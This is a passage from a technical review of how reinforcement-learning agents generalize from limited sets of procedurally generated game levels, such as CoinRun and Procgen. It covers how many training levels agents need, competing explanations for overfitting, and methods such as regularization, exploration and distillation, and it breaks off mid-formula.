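The experiments on training-set size required a lot of computation. One run of one Procgen game at the harder setting took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, plus 60 hours of ordinary processor time. Testing a single training-set size across 16 games, with four runs each, took about 1,500 hours on graphics processors. Cobbe and colleagues thought it impractical to repeat the experiments for every new method, so they settled on a single size of 500 levels. A run at the easier setting, with 200 levels and 25 million timesteps, takes about three hours.

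Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize near that point. They had already proposed the same number for CoinRun because agents struggled with so few levels. They called this "an ideal training set for a benchmark" because it leaves plenty of room for methods that generalize better to improve on the results. The number is deliberately kept too low so that the test is hard. Kirk and colleagues compare this kind of limit to a limit on timesteps, which restricts how much an agent practices.

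An agent that gets a new level every episode cannot memorize any of them, so its training score is already a fair measure of how well it plays new levels. But Cobbe and colleagues warned that a change that speeds up learning on unlimited levels will not necessarily help an agent generalize from a few. They expected well-chosen training settings, in particular, to speed up learning more often than they improve generalization.

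OpenAI wrote in its announcement of Procgen that all the games require 500 to 1,000 levels "before they can generalize to new levels". This is roughly where generalization starts. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that some games need 10,000 levels, 10 to 20 times as many, to close the gap between training and test performance.

Later researchers adopted the standard and were aware of its limits. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows the same protocol and notes that PPO leaves significant gaps in all 16 games. Andres and colleagues trained on 200 Procgen levels to match earlier work, but acknowledged that this might be too few for the best generalization. For MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, they had no such precedent and used 10,000 levels. Because a benchmark with a fixed number of training levels measures only one point on each curve, a ranking at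 200 levels cannot show that a different method is better at 5,000.

### Is there a jump?

The measured curves have no threshold number of levels at which agents switch from memorizing to understanding the game, although phrases such as "before they can generalize" suggest one.

Each time the number of CoinRun training levels doubled between 100 and 4,000, IMPALA agents finished another 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points of new levels. Beyond 4,000, the gains shrank and the completion rate flattened just below 100%. The steady gains lasted longer in RandomMazes, where each of the six doublings from 1,000 to 64,000 training mazes added 3.7 to 6 points.

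The other two CoinRun curves look more like a stretched S. The Nature agents gained only about 1.6 points per doubling at the start and 5.7 points between 4,000 and 8,000 levels. In the experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the gain per doubling was about 3 points below 300 levels, 10 points between 1,000 and 3,000, and less than 1 point beyond 10,000. The closest thing to a jump in any of these data is the rise in success from 74% to 90% between 1,000 and 3,000 levels, and even that required a threefold increase in the number of levels.

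On a linear axis, where equal distances represent equal numbers of levels, the same IMPALA scores rise steeply at first and then stay almost flat. Both plots are accurate. Each extra level between 100 and 500 added about a hundred times as much to the score as each extra level between 4,000 and 8,000.

The individual runs were too similar for the smooth average to be hiding a sudden jump in each one. If each run had jumped from 67% to 97% at a different number of levels, the average would still have risen smoothly, but the runs would have differed widely in the middle of the curve. Across the five IMPALA runs in CoinRun, the standard deviation was never more than about 2 points, and the two runs by Hilton and colleagues differed by 1.5 points at 1,000 levels and half a point at 3,000.

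Agents might still learn to handle particular obstacles abruptly as the number of training levels grows. The success rate is an average over 10,000 test levels with many kinds of obstacle, so it would still rise smoothly if agents suddenly learned to deal with moving enemies at one training set size and buzzsaws at another. None of these experiments broke the curves down by obstacle.

Hilton and colleagues looked for changes inside the network. They picked out eight features from each network, each a pattern of activity that might correspond to something on the screen. Two researchers then judged how many made sense to a person, passing a feature if it responded consistently to coins, for example, but not if it responded to bits of background. On average, about 15% to 20% of the features passed for agents trained on 100 to 1,000 levels, with a low of 13% at 300. The share was 35% at 3,000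 levels, 68% at 10,000, and around 84% at 30,000 and 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the two raters sometimes disagreed by more than 40 percentage points about the same network, and the researchers call the results "primarily illustrative". The features began to make sense over the same range in which the agents began to play new levels well, and both changes were gradual.

The IMPALA agents' generalization gap shrank almost fortyfold between 100 levels and 8,000, from 32.8 points to 0.8. Over the same range, the upper bound used by Garcin and colleagues shrinks only about sixfold for an agent that always recognizes its level. The difference is consistent with agents relying less on recognizing levels when they trained on more of them, on top of the purely statistical benefit of a larger sample. This evidence is only suggestive, because an upper bound and a measured gap need not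 shrink at the same rate.

### What the required number depends on

Because the curves are gradual, any "required number of levels" depends on the criterion chosen. The table below applies three criteria to the experiments that report success as a percentage. Each entry is the smallest training set tested that met the criterion.

| Experiment | Finishes 90% of new levels | Gap under 5 points | Gap under 1 point |
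|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, IMPALA network | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| CoinRun, Nature network | Unlimited only | 8,000 | Unlimited only |
| CoinRun, Hilton and colleagues | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| RandomMazes | 32,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |

For CoinRun alone, estimates of how many levels an agent needs range from 2,000 to 30,000. Two of the estimates for the Nature network exceed the largest finite number of levels the researchers tried. The gap between training and test performance is also a poor criterion by itself. Nature agents trained on 8,000 levels had a gap of under 5 points but finished only 84% of new levels, fewer than IMPALA agents trained on 1,000.

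CoinRun-Platforms is a stronger example of the same point. The gap had nearly vanished by 6,400 training levels, when agents scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. But with 409,600 training levels, the score on new levels was a third higher, so the gap alone was a poor guide to when to stop adding levels. Since there was hardly any memorization left to reduce, the extra levels apparently made the agents better at the game, on new and training levels equally.

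The number of levels an agent needs depends at least as much on the game as on the criterion. In the MiniGrid tasks that Andres and colleagues used, 1,000 levels were enough for agents to perform similarly on training levels and new ones, which the researchers attribute to MiniGrid's levels varying less than Procgen's. The comparison is loose because the MiniGrid agents learned partly by imitating their own best attempts, got an extra reward for exploring, and trained for 10 to 20 million timesteps instead of 200 million.

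Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, ran a similar test in NetHack, a difficult dungeon game from 1987. Scores on new seeds rose steadily with the number of training seeds, and the gap between training and new seeds was narrow from about 1,000 training seeds. It's surprising that such a complicated game needed no more seeds than a set of small grid worlds. One reason may be that each NetHack seed generates a whole dungeon with more than 50 floors, much more than a CoinRun seed does. Another may be that the agents only got through the early stages of the game, where there is less to learn.

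*Rogue-Gym* (2019), based on an older dungeon game, used small training sets of 10, 20 and 40 dungeons. Agents trained on more dungeons scored better on new ones. With 10 or 20, the score on new dungeons gradually fell during training, a sign of overfitting. With 40, a standard PPO agent with a large network held a constant score, so extra training did no harm. Closing the gap between scores on training dungeons and new ones is a much stronger requirement.

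The effect of training time is harder to separate out because each experiment fixed it in advance. Cobbe and colleagues describe their 200 million timesteps for Procgen as an arbitrary choice that followed the custom for Atari. Much shorter training would have produced smaller gaps because agents had less chance to memorize, not because they generalized better. Longer training would probably have affected agents with few levels and agents with many levels differently. Agents with few levels may gain little on new ones from more practice, as Keshari found in Heist, while agents with very many levels are often still improving when training stops, as the CoinRun-Platforms agents were at 2 billion timesteps.

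Longer training would then make the curve steeper and increase the number of levels needed to match an agent with an unlimited supply. The results of Hilton and colleagues are consistent with this. Their agents were trained much more than the original IMPALA agents and needed 30,000 levels instead of 8,000 to bring the gap under one point. But they also used a different network and a larger batch of parallel games, so the extra training may not be the reason. Testing the effect of training length would require repeating the original experiment with the same network and training sets at several training lengths.

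## 2018 to 2021: why agents trained on few levels fail on new ones

The CoinRun and Procgen experiments measured how many training levels agents need to generalize, but they did not explain why agents trained on too few levels fail on new ones. Researchers offered several explanations between 2018 and 2021. More than one can be true, but they suggest different remedies and sometimes predict different results.

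### Counting policies

The most general explanation is that an agent's average return on $N$ levels is an estimate of its average over all levels, and this estimate is poor when $N$ is small.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and take a single policy that someone chose before sampling any levels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the policy's average on $N$ independent levels differs from its true average by more than $\varepsilon$:

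$$P(\text{error} > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

By this formula, 185 levels are enough to measure a fixed policy's performance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* that a trained policy depends on the sample of training levels, so the formula doesn't apply.

The usual repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every policy the agent could have ended up with. If there are $|\Pi|$ of them, the chance that at least one has an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $|\Pi|$ times the chance for one. Setting that total equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

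$$\text{GenGap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Wang and colleagues state this for training episodes, but the argument is the same for levels.

The bound can be worked out for the networks in the CoinRun experiments. According to Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, the IMPALA network has about 622,000 parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, the network can be in at most $2^{19{,}904{,}000}$ different states, and the logarithm of that is about 13.8 million. For a gap of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the bound then requires

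$$N = \frac{13.8 \text{ million}}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 690 \text{ million levels.}$$

The bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 only with about 700 million training levels. Playing each of them once, at 100 timesteps per level, would take about 270 times as long as all of CoinRun training. In the experiment, the gap was below 0.1 with 2,000 levels. At that size the bound allows a gap of up to 59, even though the gap cannot exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out, and this one is vacuous until the training set reaches about 7 million levels.

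The bound is so weak because it covers every setting of the weights, including settings that store an arbitrary behavior for each level. Training evidently reaches only some of these settings. If it always ended at a policy from a list fixed in advance, the bound could explain the result with 2,000 levels only if the list had at most about $2^{52}$ policies. Identifying a policy on that list would take about 52 bits, less information than two of the network's parameters hold.

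Counting policies also gives the wrong direction for the effect of network size. Cobbe and colleagues trained IMPALA networks of three sizes on 500 levels of each Procgen game. The larger two, with roughly 4 and 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, generalized significantly better. The formula implies instead that the largest network needs about 16 times as many levels as the smallest for the same guarantee.

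One way to get a tighter bound is to count groups of policies that behave almost identically instead of individual policies, as *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) does. Another is PAC-Bayes, which fixes a probability distribution over policies before training and gives a looser bound the further training moves the policy from that distribution. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PAC-Bayes bounds can be much tighter when the good policies cluster together. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), Majumdar, Farid and Sonar trained robot policies to minimize such a bound directly and tested the method on a small drone that flew around obstacles.

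Useful generalization guarantees for large networks still require a lot of data and compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained them for a language model with 4 billion parameters trained to solve problems with checkable answers. Each problem corresponds to a level. They used about 440,000 to 2.5 million problems in each of four subjects, and made the change from training almost 15,000 times more compressible on average. The compressed models kept 84% to 97% of the original accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

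### Reading the wrong part of the screen

Song and colleagues studied what agents had learned in the Sonic benchmark using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The researchers then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached their target of 5,000 points on the training levels.

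An agent can use a timer to decide when to act because a fixed level never changes. If the agent plays the level in much the same way every time, it will always be near the same gap when the clock shows 12 seconds. Jumping at 12 seconds then earns as much reward as jumping at the gap, so training does not favor the rule that would work on other levels. Song and colleagues call this *observational overfitting*, meaning that the agent relies on features of the image that correlate with progress in the training levels but have no effect on how the game works.

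Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test score from 1,052 to 1,141 with the Nature network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the gain is probably real, but it is only about 10%. The clouds and textures were still visible, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from irrelevant features in total.

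To isolate the effect, the researchers built tasks in which every level has the same physics and only the observations differ. The agent receives two scrambled copies of the true state, one scrambled the same way in every level and the other scrambled at random for each level. Either copy contains everything the agent needs on a training level, but only the first helps on a new level.

The simplest of these tasks, where the policy just multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, shows why more levels help. The state consists of 100 numbers, and the level-specific version spreads them over 1,000 inputs. With a single training level, the agent can divide its reliance between the two versions in any proportion and still act perfectly. For each number the policy outputs, each further level adds 100 equations that the 1,000 weights on the level-specific inputs must satisfy. Ten further levels use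 up all the freedom in those weights, so with eleven or more levels, a policy can be perfect on the whole training set only if it ignores the level-specific inputs. By this count, the number of levels needed grows in proportion to the amount of irrelevant detail.

Below that number, training won't necessarily find the right solution on its own. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, can't remove the network's reliance on level-specific inputs, so a generalization gap is unavoidable. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the gap can be small only if the network represents training and test observations similarly.

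Song and colleagues also found evidence that larger networks may generalize better because they memorize levels less easily, despite having more capacity to do so. They showed agents only the level-specific half of the image, so that the agents could succeed only by memorizing. The Nature network memorized 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA memorized 2 but not 5, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorize even 2. This pattern may depend on the type of network and task, since a larger network memorized more in Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments.

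The design of the network affects how well an agent plays new levels, even when training scores are the same. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs on 100 CoinRun levels, and 13 of them reached the maximum training score of 10. On new levels, those 13 scored between 3 and 6.5.

### Recognizing the level from its layout

Covering the scoreboard doesn't help an agent generalize if it can still recognize each level from its layout. *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) treats each training level as an "instance", a fixed table that lists what happens after every possible sequence of actions. Many different things might lie beyond the edge of the screen in the game as a whole, but only one does in a given instance.

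Suppose only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. An agent that has passed two enemies can then identify the level and everything that comes next. It can take a running jump toward a spot it can't yet see, because the landing in that level is always safe. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which a player who knows a level by heart races through it, while someone new to the level would stop and look first.

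Memorizing in this way is not a failure of the training algorithm. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the best possible policy for the training levels and $\pi_{\text{all}}$ the best policy for the whole distribution, and let $V$ be the average return. Then

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{train}}) \ge V_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{all}}) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{all}}(\pi_{\text{all}}) \ge V_{\text{all}}(\pi_{\text{train}}).$$

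Both statements follow almost directly from the definitions. They imply that on a finite training set, the policy researchers want can score worse than one that recognizes levels, so an algorithm that maximizes training reward will move away from it.

Bertran and colleagues checked this in CoinRun, where the maximum return is 10, by comparing an agent trained on 500 levels with one trained on unlimited levels. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps.

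| Training levels | Return on the 500 levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| Unlimited | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent trained on 500 levels did better on those levels than the agent trained on unlimited levels, but worse on all others. It was also faster on the training levels that the agents finished, by an average of about 4.7 timesteps in episodes of 45 to 50 timesteps. This fits the idea that the 500-level agent plays for speed and the unlimited-level agent plays cautiously, but the difference varied a lot between levels, with a standard deviation of 8.4 timesteps. The unlimited-level agent is also only a proxy for the best general policy.

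More levels help because the agent can less easily tell which one it is in. If one level in a hundred opens with two enemies, a training set of 100 has about one such level, and the opening identifies it. A set of 10,000 has about a hundred, and they continue in different ways. Bertran and colleagues prove that as the number of levels grows, the rules the agent experiences in training become indistinguishable from the game's true rules.

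Their theory doesn't determine how many levels that takes. An agent can still recognize individual levels in a large set, because 14 yes-or-no facts are enough to tell 16,000 levels apart. But recognizing a level helps less, because the agent gets fewer attempts at each one and has far more solutions to store.

### Acting under uncertainty

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent can do badly on new levels even if it ignores the scoreboard and never memorizes a layout. A limited set of training levels is consistent with many possible versions of the full game, which agree on the training levels and differ on the others. On a new level, the agent can't tell which version it is in, so it can do badly if it acts as though it were certain.

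A partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Ghosh and colleagues call their version the *epistemic POMDP* because the agent's uncertainty comes from its limited knowledge. Each episode draws one version of the game at random, with probabilities that reflect the evidence from training, and the agent plays without knowing which one it got. If those probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this imagined task equals its expected return on new levels, so the best policy for the imagined task is also the best one for new levels.

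The paper illustrates the idea with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must pick its type from ten options. After a wrong guess, it loses 1 point and guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends after a right guess or the twentieth guess.

Suppose that after training, the evidence about a certain kind of new picture is mixed: out of 49 such pictures, 36 are shirts, 9 are coats and 4 are dresses. If the agent had only one guess, it should obviously say "shirt". With up to 20 guesses, these are the results of four strategies:

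| Strategy | First guess right | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 73% | 5.3 |
| Pick one of the three at random each time | 33% | 2.0 |
| Pick at random, with odds of 6 to 3 to 2 | 47% | 1.5 |
| Say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 73% | 0.35 |

An agent that always guesses "shirt" gets all 20 guesses wrong whenever the picture shows something else, which happens 13 times in 49. Guessing at random works better, even though the first guess is usually wrong. Ruling out wrong answers one by one works best, but the agent must remember what it has already tried.

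The odds of 6 to 3 to 2 are the best possible for an agent without memory. If such an agent picks label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ each time and $y$ is correct, it makes on average $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses. With $p(y)$ for the chance that $y$ is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is

$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1,$$

which is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. The square roots of 36, 9 and 4 are 6, 3 and 2. The formula ignores the limit of 20 guesses, which makes almost no difference here.

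Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to label 10,000 pictures. It learned to give the same answer at every step, even when that answer was wrong. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that ruled out answers that had already failed. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones. Training could not have taught it to change a wrong answer, because an agent that knows the label of every training picture never makes a mistake on them.

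More training pictures make the agent's first guess more reliable, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If an agent's first guess is right 99% of the time but it repeats its mistakes, it averages 0.2 wrong guesses per picture, about 20 times as many as an agent that changes its guess after a mistake.

When an agent is uncertain, its best action is sometimes to gather information. In another example from the same paper, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map, or it can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. In a new zoo, the map is the better choice only if the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time. The robot should therefore look through the windows until it has trained on enough zoos to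 read new maps that reliably.

Caution can also be the best policy when every version of the game has a better choice, because the agent may not know which version it is in. Imagine two equally likely versions and two buttons. Each button earns 1 point in one version and loses 2 in the other, and the winning button differs between versions. If the agent can't tell the versions apart, either button loses half a point on average, so it should press neither. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible version and still do worse than acting at random. For example, an action that earns 1 point in 99% of versions and loses 200 in the rest loses about 1 point on average. An agent that chooses at random between that action and doing nothing loses half as much.

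Evidence from Procgen is less direct than evidence from the guessing game. When a PPO agent trained on 50 levels of Maze, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below the score of the random policy it started from, as one would expect if training made it confidently wrong. A method built on the theory trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with the combination of all four. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. But the method might work for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as making individual levels harder to memorize.

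### Levels varied enough for features to form

The number of training levels also affects which features a network learns. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100 to 100,000 levels and proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that a network tends to form features people can interpret if, and only if, its training levels vary enough in the relevant respect. When levels vary little, features that fit only those levels get as much reward as general ones, such as a coin detector, so training does not favor the general ones.

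For example, the network of the agent trained on 100 levels estimated at each step how likely the agent was to finish the level, and this estimate rose smoothly as the level went on. That suggests the agent had memorized how much time was left. The features behind the estimate were based on irrelevant background objects, much like the clouds that Sonic agents relied on.

The table shows the average share of features that the two raters could make sense of, alongside the agents' success on new levels. The last column gives the lowest and highest of the four ratings (two raters each rated two networks).

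| Training levels | New levels finished | Features that made sense | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

The two measures generally rise together, but at different rates. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, agents improved on new levels while their features became no easier to interpret. Agents trained on 3,000 levels finished 90% of new levels, yet the raters could interpret only about a third of their features. Either an agent can generalize fairly well using features people don't recognize, or the ratings were too rough to detect an early improvement in interpretability.

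The method had weaknesses besides the raters' disagreements. The raters didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but could sometimes guess from how smooth the network's estimates were. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

There is better evidence that the features in the well-trained agent are real. The researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its failures from other causes barely changed.

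The hypothesis requires training levels to vary in the relevant respect. CoinRun's generator varies the layout of a level but draws on a small, fixed stock of artwork and a few simple rules. The researchers found understandable features only in the network's middle layer, which locates objects. The early layers seemed to have memorized combinations of colors, and the late layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. If the hypothesis is right, adding levels from the same generator would not fix either problem. The researchers retrained the agent with generated artwork, but one of their main techniques for seeing what a network responds to still failed. They suggest that variety may matter only where the task makes use of it.

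No study since 2024 seems to have tested the hypothesis directly by varying the number of levels and rating the features again. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a study of the Procgen game Heist, used a small network modeled on the one in the CoinRun study. That network failed to learn the game from the usual 200 to 500 levels, so the researchers trained it on unlimited levels and had no agent trained on fewer levels to compare it with.

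### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most clearly on which games need many levels. The policy-counting bound depends only on the network and the number of levels, so for a given network it requires the same number of levels for every game. Measured requirements range from about 200 levels in FruitBot to more than 10,000 in Ninja and Climber. Observational overfitting implies that games with more irrelevant detail need more levels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the RandomMazes agents had much plainer images than the CoinRun agents and still needed eight times as many levels. Memorized instances or uncertainty explain the maze results more easily, because an agent can recognize the layout of even an undecorated maze and is still unsure of the way through a new one.

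If a trained agent fails on new levels because its network has stored solutions to particular levels, its weights have to change, but if it fails because of misplaced certainty, the same network might do better by choosing its actions differently. Keshari's agents in Miner did far better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most likely one, which fits the second explanation. But random actions can also free an agent from a loop on a level it knows well, so a proper test would compare the benefit of sampling on familiar and unfamiliar levels.

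Unlike the others, the diversity hypothesis attributes understandable features to varied training levels, not to generalization itself. If a better training method allowed an agent trained on 500 levels to generalize as well as one trained on 10,000, this hypothesis implies that the first agent should still lack those features, whereas both agents should have them if the features come from generalization.

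## Since 2018: generalizing better from the same number of levels

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the learner as well as the game. In CoinRun, IMPALA agents needed far fewer levels than Nature agents to finish 80% of new ones. Researchers have since tried many other changes to the learner while keeping the training set at 200 or 500 levels.

### Regularization and randomness in CoinRun

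Regularization discourages a network from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. It was routine in supervised learning but rare in reinforcement learning, where it brought no visible benefit when researchers tested agents on their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried the standard methods on IMPALA agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels.

An L2 penalty keeps the network's weights small by adding the sum of their squares, times a small constant, to the training loss. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Both narrowed the gap, but dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as long because they learned more slowly. The best settings were an L2 constant of $10^{-4}$ and a dropout probability of 10%. Data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of each image with random colors, also raised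 scores on new levels. So did batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch.

Combining augmentation, batch normalization and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than using just one of them. The researchers suspected that all three address similar causes of poor generalization.

Randomness helped more than any of these methods. The researchers either had the game replace the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate or raised PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. The two changes helped about equally, but the researchers had little success combining either with the other methods. In the maze experiments of Zhang and colleagues, sticky actions during training had improved scores on new mazes only a little. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness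 to vary between games.

### Bigger networks and the 2020 competition

Cobbe and colleagues found that the larger IMPALA networks that generalized better from 500 Procgen levels also did better with unlimited levels, and that the small Nature network almost completely failed to learn the games. Part of a large network's advantage is therefore that it learns the games better.

A 2020 competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* by Mohanty, Poonganam and colleagues, tested many methods under identical limits. Teams submitted training programs, which the organizers ran on the 16 public Procgen games and four new games that no entrant had seen. Each agent trained for 8 million timesteps, about a third of the usual number, on one graphics processor for at most two hours. One track limited training to 200 levels per game, and the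 other had no limit on levels. Scores are on Procgen's official scale, converted to run from 0 to 1. The table lists some of the ten finalists.

| Entry | Base algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 |
| Gamma | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.490 | 0.723 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
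| Three Thirds | Reactor and Soft Actor-Critic | 0.369 | 0.692 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

Giving the baseline unlimited levels raised its score by 0.17, while replacing it with the winning program, still trained on 200 levels, raised the score by 0.41. Nine of the ten finalists did better with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels, and the tenth tied with it. With such short training, slow learning limited the baseline more than the number of levels did.

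The rankings differed between the tracks. Joao Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL went from seventh to second. Teams could enter a different program in each track, so the rankings aren't a controlled comparison of methods, but they fit the earlier warning that fast learning on unlimited levels does not guarantee good generalization from a few.

MSRL used ordinary PPO with an L2 penalty and carefully tuned the settings. The team found that augmentation, batch normalization and dropout did not help, although all three had helped in CoinRun. According to Mohanty and colleagues, augmentation sometimes added little once a team had tuned everything else. At test time, the Gamma team's agents got stuck when they always took the most likely action and died early when they sampled freely, so the team sharpened the action probabilities before sampling. Keshari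 later found that the better rule depends on the game. Sampling did better in Heist, as it had in Miner, but taking the most likely action did better in FruitBot and, in most runs, BossFight.

### Keeping level-specific information out of the policy

Two families of methods try to stop the policy from using features that only identify a level. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, list the scores of several of these methods for every Procgen game, all after 25 million timesteps on 200 levels. Normalizing those scores and averaging them over the 16 games gives this comparison:

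| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| ExpGen with PPO | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| ExpGen with IDAAC | 0.65 | 0.58 |

UCB-DrAC (2021) uses data augmentation. Simply feeding altered images to PPO causes trouble, because PPO compares an action's new probability with its probability when the agent chose it, and the agent chose it after seeing the original image. UCB-DrAC therefore runs PPO on the original images and adds a penalty for treating an altered image differently. If $f(s)$ is the altered version of image $s$, the penalty is proportional to

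$$\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s))\big) + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2.$$

The first term measures how much the action probabilities change, and the second measures the change in $V$, the network's estimate of future reward. The method also searches for the kind of alteration that works best in each game.

The estimate $V$ is a source of overfitting. Two levels can look identical at the start even though one is much longer, so an accurate estimate requires recognizing the level. PPO usually trains one network to produce both the policy and $V$, which makes the features that identify the level available to the policy. Phasic Policy Gradient partly separates the policy from $V$ by training them in alternating phases. IDAAC (Raileanu and Fergus) gives them separate networks. It also trains the policy network so that its internal features cannot be used to tell which of two moments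 in an episode came first.

Phasic Policy Gradient has the highest training score in the table and the largest gap, yet it does much better on new levels than PPO. IDAAC does even better on new levels, with a lower training score. In Maze, however, IDAAC closed most of the gap by scoring lower on its training mazes (6.4 against PPO's 9.1). Both scored 5.6 on new mazes, little better than a blind agent.

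### Exploring more widely

Zisselman and colleagues ran an experiment to explain why such methods fail in Maze. They hid the walls and the goal from the agent, which left it almost no irrelevant details to rely on. An agent with memory still solved 85% of its 128 training mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. Presumably it worked out which training maze it was in by bumping into walls. Hiding details cannot prevent this, because the route through a maze is specific to that maze.

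Their method, ExpGen, relies on a policy that generalizes more easily. It trains one policy purely to explore, with a reward at each step for reaching a view unlike the earlier views in the episode:

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar earlier images. On 200 mazes, this policy's gap between training and new mazes was 1.7%, compared with 38.8% for an agent trained to reach the goal. The researchers suggest that a good exploration route does not depend on where the goal is, so the policy has nothing to memorize from the reward.

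ExpGen also trains ten ordinary agents. At test time, if enough of them choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for a few steps and then checks again for agreement. With PPO agents, this raised the score on new levels from 5.6 to 8.3 in Maze and from 2.4 to 7.4 in Heist. Ghosh and colleagues' four-policy method, based on their theory of uncertainty, had reached 6.6 in Maze. ExpGen with PPO did slightly worse than PPO alone in Plunder and Leaper. It also needs far more practice than a single agent because it trains eleven networks. Exploring at test time is a bad idea wherever a mistake cannot be undone.

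Other methods make the agent explore more during training. An agent that takes much the same route through each of its 200 training levels becomes familiar with those routes, so one mistake on a new level can leave it somewhere unfamiliar. Explore-Go starts each episode with a period of pure exploration, so the agent learns to continue from wherever it ends up. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) introduced VSOP, which beat PPO on new levels in eight Procgen games, tied in five and trailed in three, and presents this result as further evidence that exploration aids generalization. However, competition teams that added a reward for novelty found that it sped up training slightly but left performance about the same.

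### Copying a trained agent

Distillation trains a new network to copy a finished agent. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that copies of PPO agents had generalization gaps no larger than the originals' in Procgen, and in many games they scored significantly higher on new levels. The paper's explanation is that an agent's training targets keep changing as it improves, while the copy learns from fixed ones.

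Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether averaging several copies helps. For tasks whose levels are rotated versions of one another, they proved a bound of the form

$$J^* - J \le C\left(c_1\,\kappa + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{M}}\right),$$

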